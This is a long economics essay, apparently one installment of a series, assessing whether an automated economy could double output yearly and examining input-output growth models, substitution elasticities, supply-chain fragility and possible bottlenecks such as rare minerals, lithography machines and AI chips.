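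Redesigning the solar panels might reverse this. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, and Binder considers panels and other grid equipment built to last one year instead of 25. He estimates that a system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines could take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, compared with about a year for today's panels. The ten-day figure excludes the energy needed to build the factories. The design also uses perovskite tandem cells, which manufacturers don't yet make at scale.

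The new recipe also needs scarce materials. Supplying 100 terawatts, between five and six times today's energy use, would take about 310,000 tonnes of caesium, compared with known reserves of at most 190,000 tonnes, and 9.1 million tonnes of iodine, compared with at most 6.3 million. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. But neither element appears as a constraint in a calculation based on 2017 recipes, so changing a recipe can create supply problems as well as remove them.

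### Using recipes from 1947 onwards

Older input-output tables allow a test that doesn't assume an elasticity. Binder calculates the maximum growth rate with free labour from US tables going back to 1947 and finds that it has more than halved since then. Manufacturers became more productive per worker mainly by using more and better machines, which raised the capital needed per unit of output. If labour is almost free, a steel mill with 50 workers and little machinery may be a better investment than one with five workers and far more machinery, even though it produces less per worker.

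Binder imagines each year's economy as an island with its own recipes. He uses five islands (1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017) and lets them trade goods that have stayed similar enough to compare. Of the 398 industries in the 2017 table, 97 make such goods, and he sorts them by how reliable the comparison is:

- **Most reliable:** Binder compares physical quantities, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, without adjusting for quality.
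- **Less reliable:** he still compares physical quantities, but the product itself has changed somewhat.
- **Least reliable:** he compares the value of sales after inflation, mostly between 1987 and 2017.

A linear program then finds the combination of recipes that grows fastest. It can't take only the best parts of an old recipe. A 1972 aluminium smelter also has to use 1972 construction methods and law firms, so the test may miss some gains from mixing old and new methods. Heavy industrial goods tend to come from the oldest islands and machinery tends to come from 1987, while 1972 contributes little.

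With only the most reliable group and no inputs for staff, the economy grows at 1.12 a year and doubles in just over 7 months. With all 97 goods, better-run plants and redesigned equipment, it grows at 1.69 to 1.84 a year and doubles in about 4.5 to 5 months. Binder omits the CES calculation here because choosing older, more labour-intensive recipes already captures the same effect.

The figure of 1.12 seems more useful because it supports the idea that cheap labour would raise growth and relies on methods that real factories have used. The higher figures also depend on weaker comparisons and uncertain equipment ceilings. They assume that the gap between average and good plants was the same in earlier decades as it is now, which may be wrong. Even the oldest recipes are partly reconstructions, because Binder has to use the 1963 mix of equipment for 1947. Some of the capital factories have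 added since then controls pollution, and people might not want to give that up.

### Can old recipes supply modern chips and robots?

In Binder's model, only the 2017 island can build robots and computing equipment, which it ships to the others, so 1947 factories never have to make chips. The problem is that robot and chip makers can buy some of their inputs from older islands as if those inputs were identical to modern ones.

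That is reasonable for electricity. A modern factory can use power from a 1947 generating station, perhaps with some extra equipment to keep the voltage steady. Metals are less certain, because robot motors need steel with particular magnetic properties and chipmakers need materials far purer than ordinary industrial grades. If an old smelter's metal needs further refining, a tonne-for-tonne comparison leaves out the refining equipment.

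Machinery is the most doubtful case because Binder compares it by inflation-adjusted value. Two grinding machines from 1987 might together be worth as much as one from 2017 yet be unable to finish a gear to the same tolerance. An economy could probably build most of its structures, power stations and ordinary machines with older methods and keep modern methods for precise parts. But then the suppliers of those parts would have to expand as fast as everything else without falling back on older methods. This is harder to check with the older tables because they are less detailed. The 1947 table has 192 industries, so a specialised supplier is even easier to overlook there than in the 2017 table.

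### Replacing machines with labour, but not copper with aluminium

Binder's model mainly allows substitution between capital and labour. A factory can use more robots and fewer specialised machines, but the CES calculation keeps its purchases of materials and parts at 2017 levels, apart from the energy that robots use. Better management reduces the use of all inputs without substituting one for another. In the historical test, an industry's materials change only when it adopts the whole recipe from another year, so a motor-maker can't switch from copper to aluminium just because copper becomes expensive.

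This probably makes growth too slow in some cases, because replacing a scarce material can greatly affect growth. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on the Industrial Revolution, when population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly from 1750 onwards. If the economy had continued to need as much land as before, rents would have soared. They stayed almost flat, probably because coal replaced wood and other organic energy sources, which take up land. That change took decades, though, and an economy that doubled every year would have much less time to make a similar one.

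Assuming a fixed mix of materials can also make growth look easier than it would be. Most American steel now comes from furnaces that melt scrap from old cars, machines and buildings. An economy that doubled every year would soon have far too little scrap, so steelmakers would have to smelt more ore, which takes more equipment and energy. In both examples, the outcome depends on how easily one material can replace another, which estimates of substitution between capital and labour don't measure.

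### Savings that add up along the chain

A long supply chain can tie up capital and add delays, but it also gives producers more places to save when technology improves. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018) show in *How production networks amplify economic growth* that an industry's price falls both because the industry itself becomes more productive and because its inputs become cheaper.

Suppose every stage in the cordless-drill example becomes 2 per cent more productive each year and wages stay constant. Materials firms buy nothing from other firms, so their prices fall by 2 per cent a year. Component makers spend half their revenue on materials, so their prices fall by 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 per cent. The drill maker spends 60 per cent of its revenue on components, so its price for drills falls by 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 per cent.

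McNerney and colleagues measure the length of a chain with the *output multiplier*, which is 1 plus the average multiplier of an industry's inputs, weighted by their shares of its spending. Labour counts as an input with a multiplier of zero. The drill maker's multiplier is 1.9, and multiplying it by the 2 per cent improvement gives the same 3.8 per cent.

McNerney and colleagues test the idea using data from 1995 to 2009 on 35 industries in each of 40 countries. After adjusting for wages, they find that cheaper inputs lowered the average industry's price by 1.65 per cent a year, compared with 1.06 per cent from the industry's own improvement. Cheaper inputs contributed more to the price decline than the industry's own improvement in 64 per cent of industries. In China, the price of electrical and optical equipment fell by about 10 per cent a year, and cheaper inputs accounted for 6.2 percentage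 points of that fall.

For each additional unit of chain length, prices fell 1.6 percentage points a year faster, compared with the model's prediction of 1.0. The difference arises because industries with longer chains also improved somewhat faster themselves. The pattern also appears when the same industry is compared across countries (correlation −0.39), so it is not just a contrast between manufacturing and services. Countries with longer chains in 1995 saw GDP per hour grow faster over the following 14 years (correlation 0.53), but their industries also tended to improve faster, so chain length explains only part of that relationship.

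The benefit of a longer chain depends on having several stages that can each find savings of their own. Splitting a factory into two firms would raise its output multiplier without creating any new savings. The engineers would have the same ideas as before, and each firm would contribute part of the improvement that the factory used to make.

The same effect works in an automated economy, although machines take the place of workers. In the two-good economy, suppose that every producer needs 10 per cent less of each input. The growth rate becomes:

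1 / (0.9 + 0.36 × 1.35) = 0.72 a year

This is 15 per cent above the original 0.625. If machine-making needed no metal, the same improvement would raise growth by only 11 per cent. The gain is larger with metal in the chain because the improvement reduces both the metal needed per machine and the machines needed per unit of metal.

Models that add technical progress need to specify where it happens. If a model makes each of 398 industries 2 per cent more productive a year, finished machines will get cheaper by more than 2 per cent a year, because their makers also pay less for parts and materials. But an experience curve for robots, such as Forethought's, describes the price of the whole robot and so already includes suppliers' savings. Adding those savings separately would count them twice.

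### When one industry falls behind

If the materials firms in the drill example stopped improving while everyone else continued, drill prices would fall by 3.2 per cent a year instead of 3.8. That is a small loss, but it assumes that the other firms' progress doesn't depend on the materials firms. Bombarde and Krause (2023), in *Interdependent Total Factor Productivity in an Input-Output model*, consider industries that learn from their suppliers. In the long run, the productivity growth γ of industry i in their model is:

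γᵢ = (growth from its own research and experience) + β × (sum of aᵢⱼ·γⱼ over its suppliers)

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of industry i's spending that goes to supplier j, and β, which is below 1, measures how strongly industry i learns from its suppliers. If β is 0.5 and each industry's own efforts raise its productivity by 2 per cent a year, drill prices fall by 4.9 per cent a year. If the materials firms stop improving, drill prices fall by 3.8 per cent a year. The loss is 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.6, because customers lose both cheaper materials and some of their own productivity growth.

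Bombarde and Krause don't estimate how large this effect is in practice, but they cite work by Acemoglu and colleagues that attributes part of the slowdown in US productivity growth to lagging sectors. These sectors resemble the weak links in Jones and Tonetti, except that they are industries instead of tasks. In Bombarde and Krause's formula, a laggard also does less harm than a weak link could. A supplier that stops improving slows its customers' progress in proportion to its share of their spending, so a supplier with 1 per cent of that spending would barely matter, even if nobody could replace its product.

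## Specialised inputs that sector averages hide

In Bombarde and Krause's formula, customers can buy as much as they want from a lagging supplier, so the worst outcome is that its product stays expensive. If they can't buy enough, a supplier that receives 0.1 per cent of their spending could stop them from expanding at all. Dollar totals and industry tables can't show such a bottleneck, because an industry's measured output can double while output of one essential product within it hardly grows.

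The objection that a specialised input could hold back growth is difficult to rule out, because an economy has millions of products and only one needs to be slow to expand, essential and irreplaceable. But the objection is weak if the critic can't name the product, since people could have raised the same worry before every past expansion.

### A tiny part in the two-good economy

The economy of machines and metal grows at 0.625 a year. Now let every machine also contain a special seal. A unit of seals costs as much as a machine, but each machine contains only 0.001 units. If producing one unit of seals a year takes c machines, the growth rate is:

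1 / (1.6 + 0.001 × c)

| Machines needed to produce one unit of seals a year | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| 1.5, as for metal | 0.624 |
| 30 | 0.613 |
| 300 | 0.526 |
| 1,000 | 0.385 |

Seals limit the economy through the capital needed to make them. They barely slow it when they need 20 times as much capital as metal, and do serious harm only when they need hundreds of times as much.

A quantity limit works differently. Suppose seals need no more capital than metal, but their makers can't expand output at a rate above 0.2 a year, whatever anyone pays. If every machine needs a seal, machine output can't grow faster than that either. The economy then doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 1.1, however little the seals cost.

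The slowdown may come late, though. If machine-makers now use a tenth of all seals and can outbid the other buyers, they can expand until they use the whole supply. Their demand grows at about 0.62 a year and supply at 0.2, so the shortage begins after roughly five and a half years. By then, machine output is about 30 times its starting level, so a model that covers only the first four doublings could ignore the seals.

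Averages can hide such a limit completely. In another version of the example, the scarce item is a master tool, with one needed for every 1,000 machines. Only master tools can make master tools, and five of them working together make one a year. Their number therefore can't grow at a rate above 0.2 a year, and the economy grows at just under that rate.

A statistician who counts tools and machines as a single industry would see almost nothing unusual. At today's proportions, the combined industry needs 1.004 units of equipment per unit of yearly output instead of 1.000, so the calculated growth rate is 0.62, three times the true rate. Binder's payback time for machine tools would not reflect a loop like this either, because it relies on average capital data for all machinery.

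### What could cap supply at any price

Hard caps on manufactured goods are rare, because producers can usually build another factory. Minerals are more obvious candidates for hard caps, but several of those caps can be avoided.

Dysprosium makes up 2 to 4 per cent of the mass of heat-resistant magnets and occurs in fixed ratios with other rare earths. Binder estimates that producers who wanted only the dysprosium would have to mine and process 50 to 100 times its mass, then stockpile or discard the rest. This is wasteful, but it means that supply is limited by cost rather than quantity. Substituting ferrite magnets is harder, because they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

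Iridium is in tighter supply. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes a year, and one type of electrolyser for making hydrogen needs about 400 kg per gigawatt of capacity. Even if its makers used all the iridium produced, they could build only about 19 gigawatts a year. Alkaline electrolysers need no iridium, so this limit does not apply to hydrogen production as a whole.

One of Binder's readers raised gold and silver, calculating that extracting today's output from common rock would cost more than the whole economy. Electronics makers do use gold, but vaults and jewellery hold enough to supply them for several hundred years at the current rate. If their use doubled every year, that stock would last only eight or nine years, which is still long enough that gold would not limit early growth.

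For manufactured inputs, time is more likely to be the problem. A specialised machine may need parts that only a few firms know how to make, or a factory that takes months to tune. AI could supply the missing expertise, and more money could pay for more production lines, but neither does much to shorten steps that must happen in sequence, such as building a plant, making the first batch and testing whether it lasts. These steps limit growth over a year or two, but rarely over a decade.

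### How substitution sets the ceiling

All of this assumes that nobody can replace the seal. The CES function shows how much depends on that assumption. If an input with weight *a* stays fixed while every other input grows without limit, output can rise at most by a factor of:

a^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table uses a weight of 0.1 per cent, the same as the seal's. The last column shows when the shortage would start to dominate if the input grew at 0.2 a year and everything else grew at 0.62.

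| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output if the input stays fixed | Years until the shortage dominates |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.61, GATE's value for labour tasks | 41,000 times | 25 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 times | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 times | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 times | 0 |

Growth eventually falls to 0.2 a year for every elasticity in the table. This happens within about two doublings at an elasticity of 0.1, but takes so long at 0.61 that it hardly matters. The dispute over hidden bottlenecks is therefore mostly about whether the right elasticity is near 0.1 or near 0.6, and how long it stays there.

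A constant elasticity is also a strange assumption for a real shortage. By the time the shortage starts to dominate, the seal's share of all costs has risen from 0.1 per cent to half. Long before then, engineers would have a reason to design machines that don't need the seal.

### How easily real producers replace inputs

The earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in March 2011 cut off parts to some factories in the United States without damaging the factories or their customers, which let economists isolate the effect of losing inputs unusually well. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, followed American factories, including the affiliates of Japanese companies, which bought many of their parts from Japan.

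Output at the Japanese-owned factories fell by about the same percentage as their imports from Japan, which is close to what would happen if they could only use inputs in fixed proportions. Boehm and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution is about 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and near zero between materials as a whole and the factories' own labour and capital.

These factories were probably among the least flexible buyers, since many of their parts came from a parent company and fitted only its designs. They also had only months to adjust. A less harmful shortage in the same disaster involved a glittering car-paint pigment made at a single plant, which was damaged. Carmakers stopped offering a few colours but kept building cars.

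Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, estimates elasticities of substitution for whole US industries from yearly changes in input prices and purchases. He uses shifts in military spending to isolate price changes that the buyers didn't cause. He finds an elasticity between different intermediate inputs of about 0.1 or lower. Because these inputs are so hard to substitute for each other, he attributes at least half of the fluctuations in US output to shocks in particular industries.

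At face value, an elasticity of 0.1 applies over a year as well as over a few months, but Atalay's inputs are broad categories such as metals and chemicals. A factory that can't replace metal with chemicals may still easily replace one alloy with another. It could also depend on a part that has no replacement, which the category average would hide.

The pandemic showed that sector averages can mislead. *Forecasting the Propagation of Pandemic Shocks with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* (Pichler, Pangallo, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2022) used a survey in which industry analysts rated the inputs of 55 industries as critical, important or non-critical, based on whether production could continue for two months without them. A steelworks, for instance, can't produce without iron ore, but it can manage without restaurant meals and management consultants.

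With these ratings, the model forecast that UK output would fall by 21.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, and the actual fall was 22.1 per cent. A version with strict fixed proportions, in which the consultants are as essential as the ore, predicted a far deeper fall. Lockdowns directly caused much of the fall, so the close match is only partial evidence about the inputs. Still, the comparison suggests that a list of critical inputs is more useful than a single elasticity. The survey's categories were industries, though, so it couldn't identify a specific irreplaceable part, such as a seal.

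Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 tested public forecasts of what would happen. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas. *What If?* (Bachmann, Baqaee, Bayer and colleagues, 2022) estimated that ending Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Others expected shortages to cascade from chemicals through the rest of manufacturing, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War.

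*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares the forecasts with what happened. Germany replaced much of the lost gas with imports from elsewhere and cut its gas consumption by about 20 per cent overall and 26 per cent in industry. Production in energy-intensive industries dropped sharply, but total industrial output fell only slightly and the country had a mild recession.

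A rough calculation shows how badly fixed proportions would have done. If gas accounts for 1 per cent of spending and its use falls by 20 per cent, output falls by:

- 20 per cent under fixed proportions
- 2.7 per cent at an elasticity of 0.05
- 0.7 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1

Even an elasticity this low was enough to prevent a collapse. But the case is less reassuring for an industrial explosion, because Germany had several months of warning and a mild winter. It could also import ammonia and other gas-intensive products instead of making them, which the world as a whole cannot do.

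Over longer periods, producers look much more flexible. In *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, Peter and Ruane (2023) study Indian factories after India's tariff cuts in the 1990s, which permanently changed the relative prices of inputs. Over several years, factories shifted spending towards the inputs that had become cheaper, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is well above 1. At such an elasticity, output can keep growing however scarce one input becomes.

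That result is also based on broad categories of inputs. Tariff cuts made some goods cheaper, whereas a bottleneck makes one good scarce, and a factory that buys more of a cheap new input may still be unable to give up an old one entirely.

### Losing an input and failing to expand it

Most of this evidence concerns existing factories whose inputs became unavailable or more expensive. In an industrial explosion, producers can face a shortage even if they keep their current supply, because they need twice as much the next year and can't get it.

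A working factory can't easily change which inputs its machines accept, but an engineer designing a new factory can plan around a shortage. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all capital is less than a year old, compared with probably less than a tenth today. The flexibility of new designs would therefore matter far more than it does now, and estimates from the 2011 earthquake are too pessimistic for most of the capital in such an economy.

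Rapid growth also makes it harder for producers to adjust. The Indian factories had years to do so, but an economy that doubles every year grows 128-fold in seven years. If finding a replacement for a scarce part takes three years of design, testing and retooling, demand for the part would grow eightfold before the replacement was ready.

It's unclear whether substitution depends mainly on calendar time or on how many new factories people build. Capable AI should speed up design work a lot, and a thousand new plants can run a thousand experiments at once, but durability tests are harder to speed up. My best estimate from the evidence is an elasticity of substitution near 0.1 for the first few months of an unexpected shortage and above 0.6 after several years, but nobody has measured it in an economy growing anywhere near as fast as in an industrial explosion.

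### Why small sectors can matter more than their sales

Economists' standard argument for ignoring small sectors is Hulten's theorem, which holds that, in an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales. By that measure, a supermarket chain and a group of power stations with the same sales are equally important.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show why multiplying the cut in an input's supply by its initial spending share fails for large shocks. When an essential input becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers spend a larger share of their income on it, so each further cut does more damage than the one before. A better approximation uses the average of the input's spending share before and after the shock.

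They apply this to the oil shocks of the 1970s. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979. Multiplying a 13 per cent cut in supply by the 1972 share gives a loss of about 0.2 per cent of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7 per cent, gives about 0.6 per cent, which is almost three times as large but still far below the 13 per cent loss that fixed proportions would imply.

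The same mechanism slows long-run growth when some industries improve more slowly than others, because spending gradually moves towards the slower ones. According to Baqaee and Farhi, this reduced the total rise in US productivity between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. A rising share of spending is therefore a warning sign that an input is lagging. If seals went from 0.1 to 2 per cent of machine costs in a year, planners would know to investigate them, even if no model had listed seals beforehand.

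Complexity creates a different risk, which Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) analyse in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*. Each product needs m different inputs, and its maker has n possible suppliers for each. Any one supply relationship works with probability x, but the supplier must itself be able to produce. In a very deep supply chain, the share r of firms that can produce satisfies:

r = [1 − (1 − x·r)^n]^m

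Since r appears on both sides of the equation, problems at one stage affect the next. The table gives some solutions for firms with two possible suppliers for each input.

| Inputs per product | Reliability below which production collapses | Share of firms producing just above that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Close to 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 95% | 94% |
| 10 | 97% | 97% |

If each product needs only one input, output falls gradually as supply relationships become less reliable, but if it needs several, output collapses abruptly once reliability falls below a threshold. In a network where each product needs ten inputs, 97 per cent of firms may be producing when a small further drop in reliability would stop them all. Extra suppliers lower the threshold considerably. For products with five inputs, it falls from 95 to 68 per cent reliability if each input has four possible suppliers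 instead of two.

Firms don't necessarily stay away from the edge, either. Each pays for its own reliability, but its customers get part of the benefit, so it invests less in reliability than would be best for everyone.

The total collapse shouldn't be taken literally. The formula leaves out stocks of parts and the time firms have to find new suppliers, and it assumes that the chain has infinitely many stages. It also describes broken relationships, not slow expansion. But an economy doubling every year would rely mostly on suppliers less than a year old, many of them making difficult parts for the first time, and an input-output model assumes that they all deliver.

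### Whether chip production could keep up

Advanced chips are the best-developed example of a possible hidden bottleneck. In an exchange in the comments on the first part of Binder's series, one commenter doubted that spending alone could scale up chipmaking. The commenter thought chipmaking might limit growth from the fourth doubling rather than the first, but still didn't expect it to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

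Binder replies that chips need little capital and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. These points address cost and delay, but not whether the makers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and of the lenses and lasers inside them, can expand fast enough.

In an invented example, chipmakers have 300 lithography machines and receive 50 more a year. Doubling the stock within a year would require a sixfold jump in deliveries. If deliveries instead grew by 20 per cent a year, the stock would reach about 670 machines after five years, or 2.2 times its starting level. Five annual doublings would bring it to 32 times that level. Chipmakers could get more from each machine, or use larger features for some chips, but these measures would have to make up a roughly 14-fold difference.

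Binder's 398-industry table has a separate row for semiconductors, so chips are partly visible in his data. The international tables used in an OECD working paper, *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, also separate chips from other electronics. But a single row for semiconductors averages the most advanced processors with the cheap chips in a washing machine. A complete test would need separate rows for advanced chips and for the machines that make them, with capital data for each.

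Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is faster than an economy doubling annually would require, but much slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. The evidence of a further slowdown since 2024 isn't statistically significant.

However, this figure combines the number of chips with improvements in each chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Each chip was therefore about 21 per cent more powerful on average. Most of the increase came from making more chips, but these figures cover only one supplier in one quarter.

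AI chips can also take factory capacity from phones and other products while they use a small part of the total, much as machine-makers in the earlier example could outbid other buyers of seals. Epoch AI's figure therefore shows that AI developers can get far more computing each year, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the world could double its chip factories.

The stronger case against a chip bottleneck is that a given task needs less and less computing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, for three years. Cheaper hardware explains only part of this fall, because hardware has improved much more slowly. If the decline in computing per task continued for even two more years, the same chips could do the work of many times as many people.

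The starting stock of AI chips is also large. Stewart describes an estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using the leading models. Working around the clock, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The US has about 160 million workers, so even the low end nearly matches its workforce. This assumes that the agents can do the work and that nobody needs the chips for anything else. Controlling robots might also take more computing than office work. Even so, the estimate supports the commenter's version in which chips become scarce after several doublings, and makes a shortage during the first doubling less likely.

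Stewart also summarises a study by Daniel Carey that uses input-output data to trace chips through the supply chains of finished goods. Chipmakers receive $5.70 for every $1,000 of final demand in the US and $15.20 for every $1,000 in China, so China is about 2.7 times as exposed. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the study also models the effects of a Taiwan shock and of decoupling.

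These shares are a fair guide to the effect of somewhat more expensive chips, but they can greatly understate the effect of losing chips. If the US lost 30 per cent of its chips, a share of 0.57 per cent would imply a loss of only about 0.2 per cent of output. With a CES function, the loss would be 1.4 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.1 and 9 per cent at 0.05. With fixed proportions, it would be the full 30 per cent. The shares are also for 2022, before most of the spending on AI data centres.

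Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the US and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of world GDP. This estimate covers an entire war between the two largest economies, so the part due to chips could be much smaller, though people sometimes use such figures to show how much chips matter.

Classifying suppliers by headquarters also hides dependence on factories elsewhere. American chipmakers buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year, 95 per cent of it from companies based in the US, Europe or Japan. Liang and Wang (2026), in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*, report that only 68 per cent is made or assembled there. Counting by headquarters would therefore understate the share made elsewhere by 27 percentage points.

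The shortages of 2026 fit the pattern of small, essential inputs quite well. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tighter supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* adds high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data quickly. A table with a single row for semiconductors would not show a memory shortage separately.

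So far, the shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, with use by AI-focused centres tripling. The IEA considers much faster growth less likely in the near term because of the bottlenecks, but says investment in relieving them could raise growth later, as would be expected if they limit quantity only temporarily. However, tripling in five years means doubling only about every three years, and suppliers are planning for ordinary customers who might cancel their orders.
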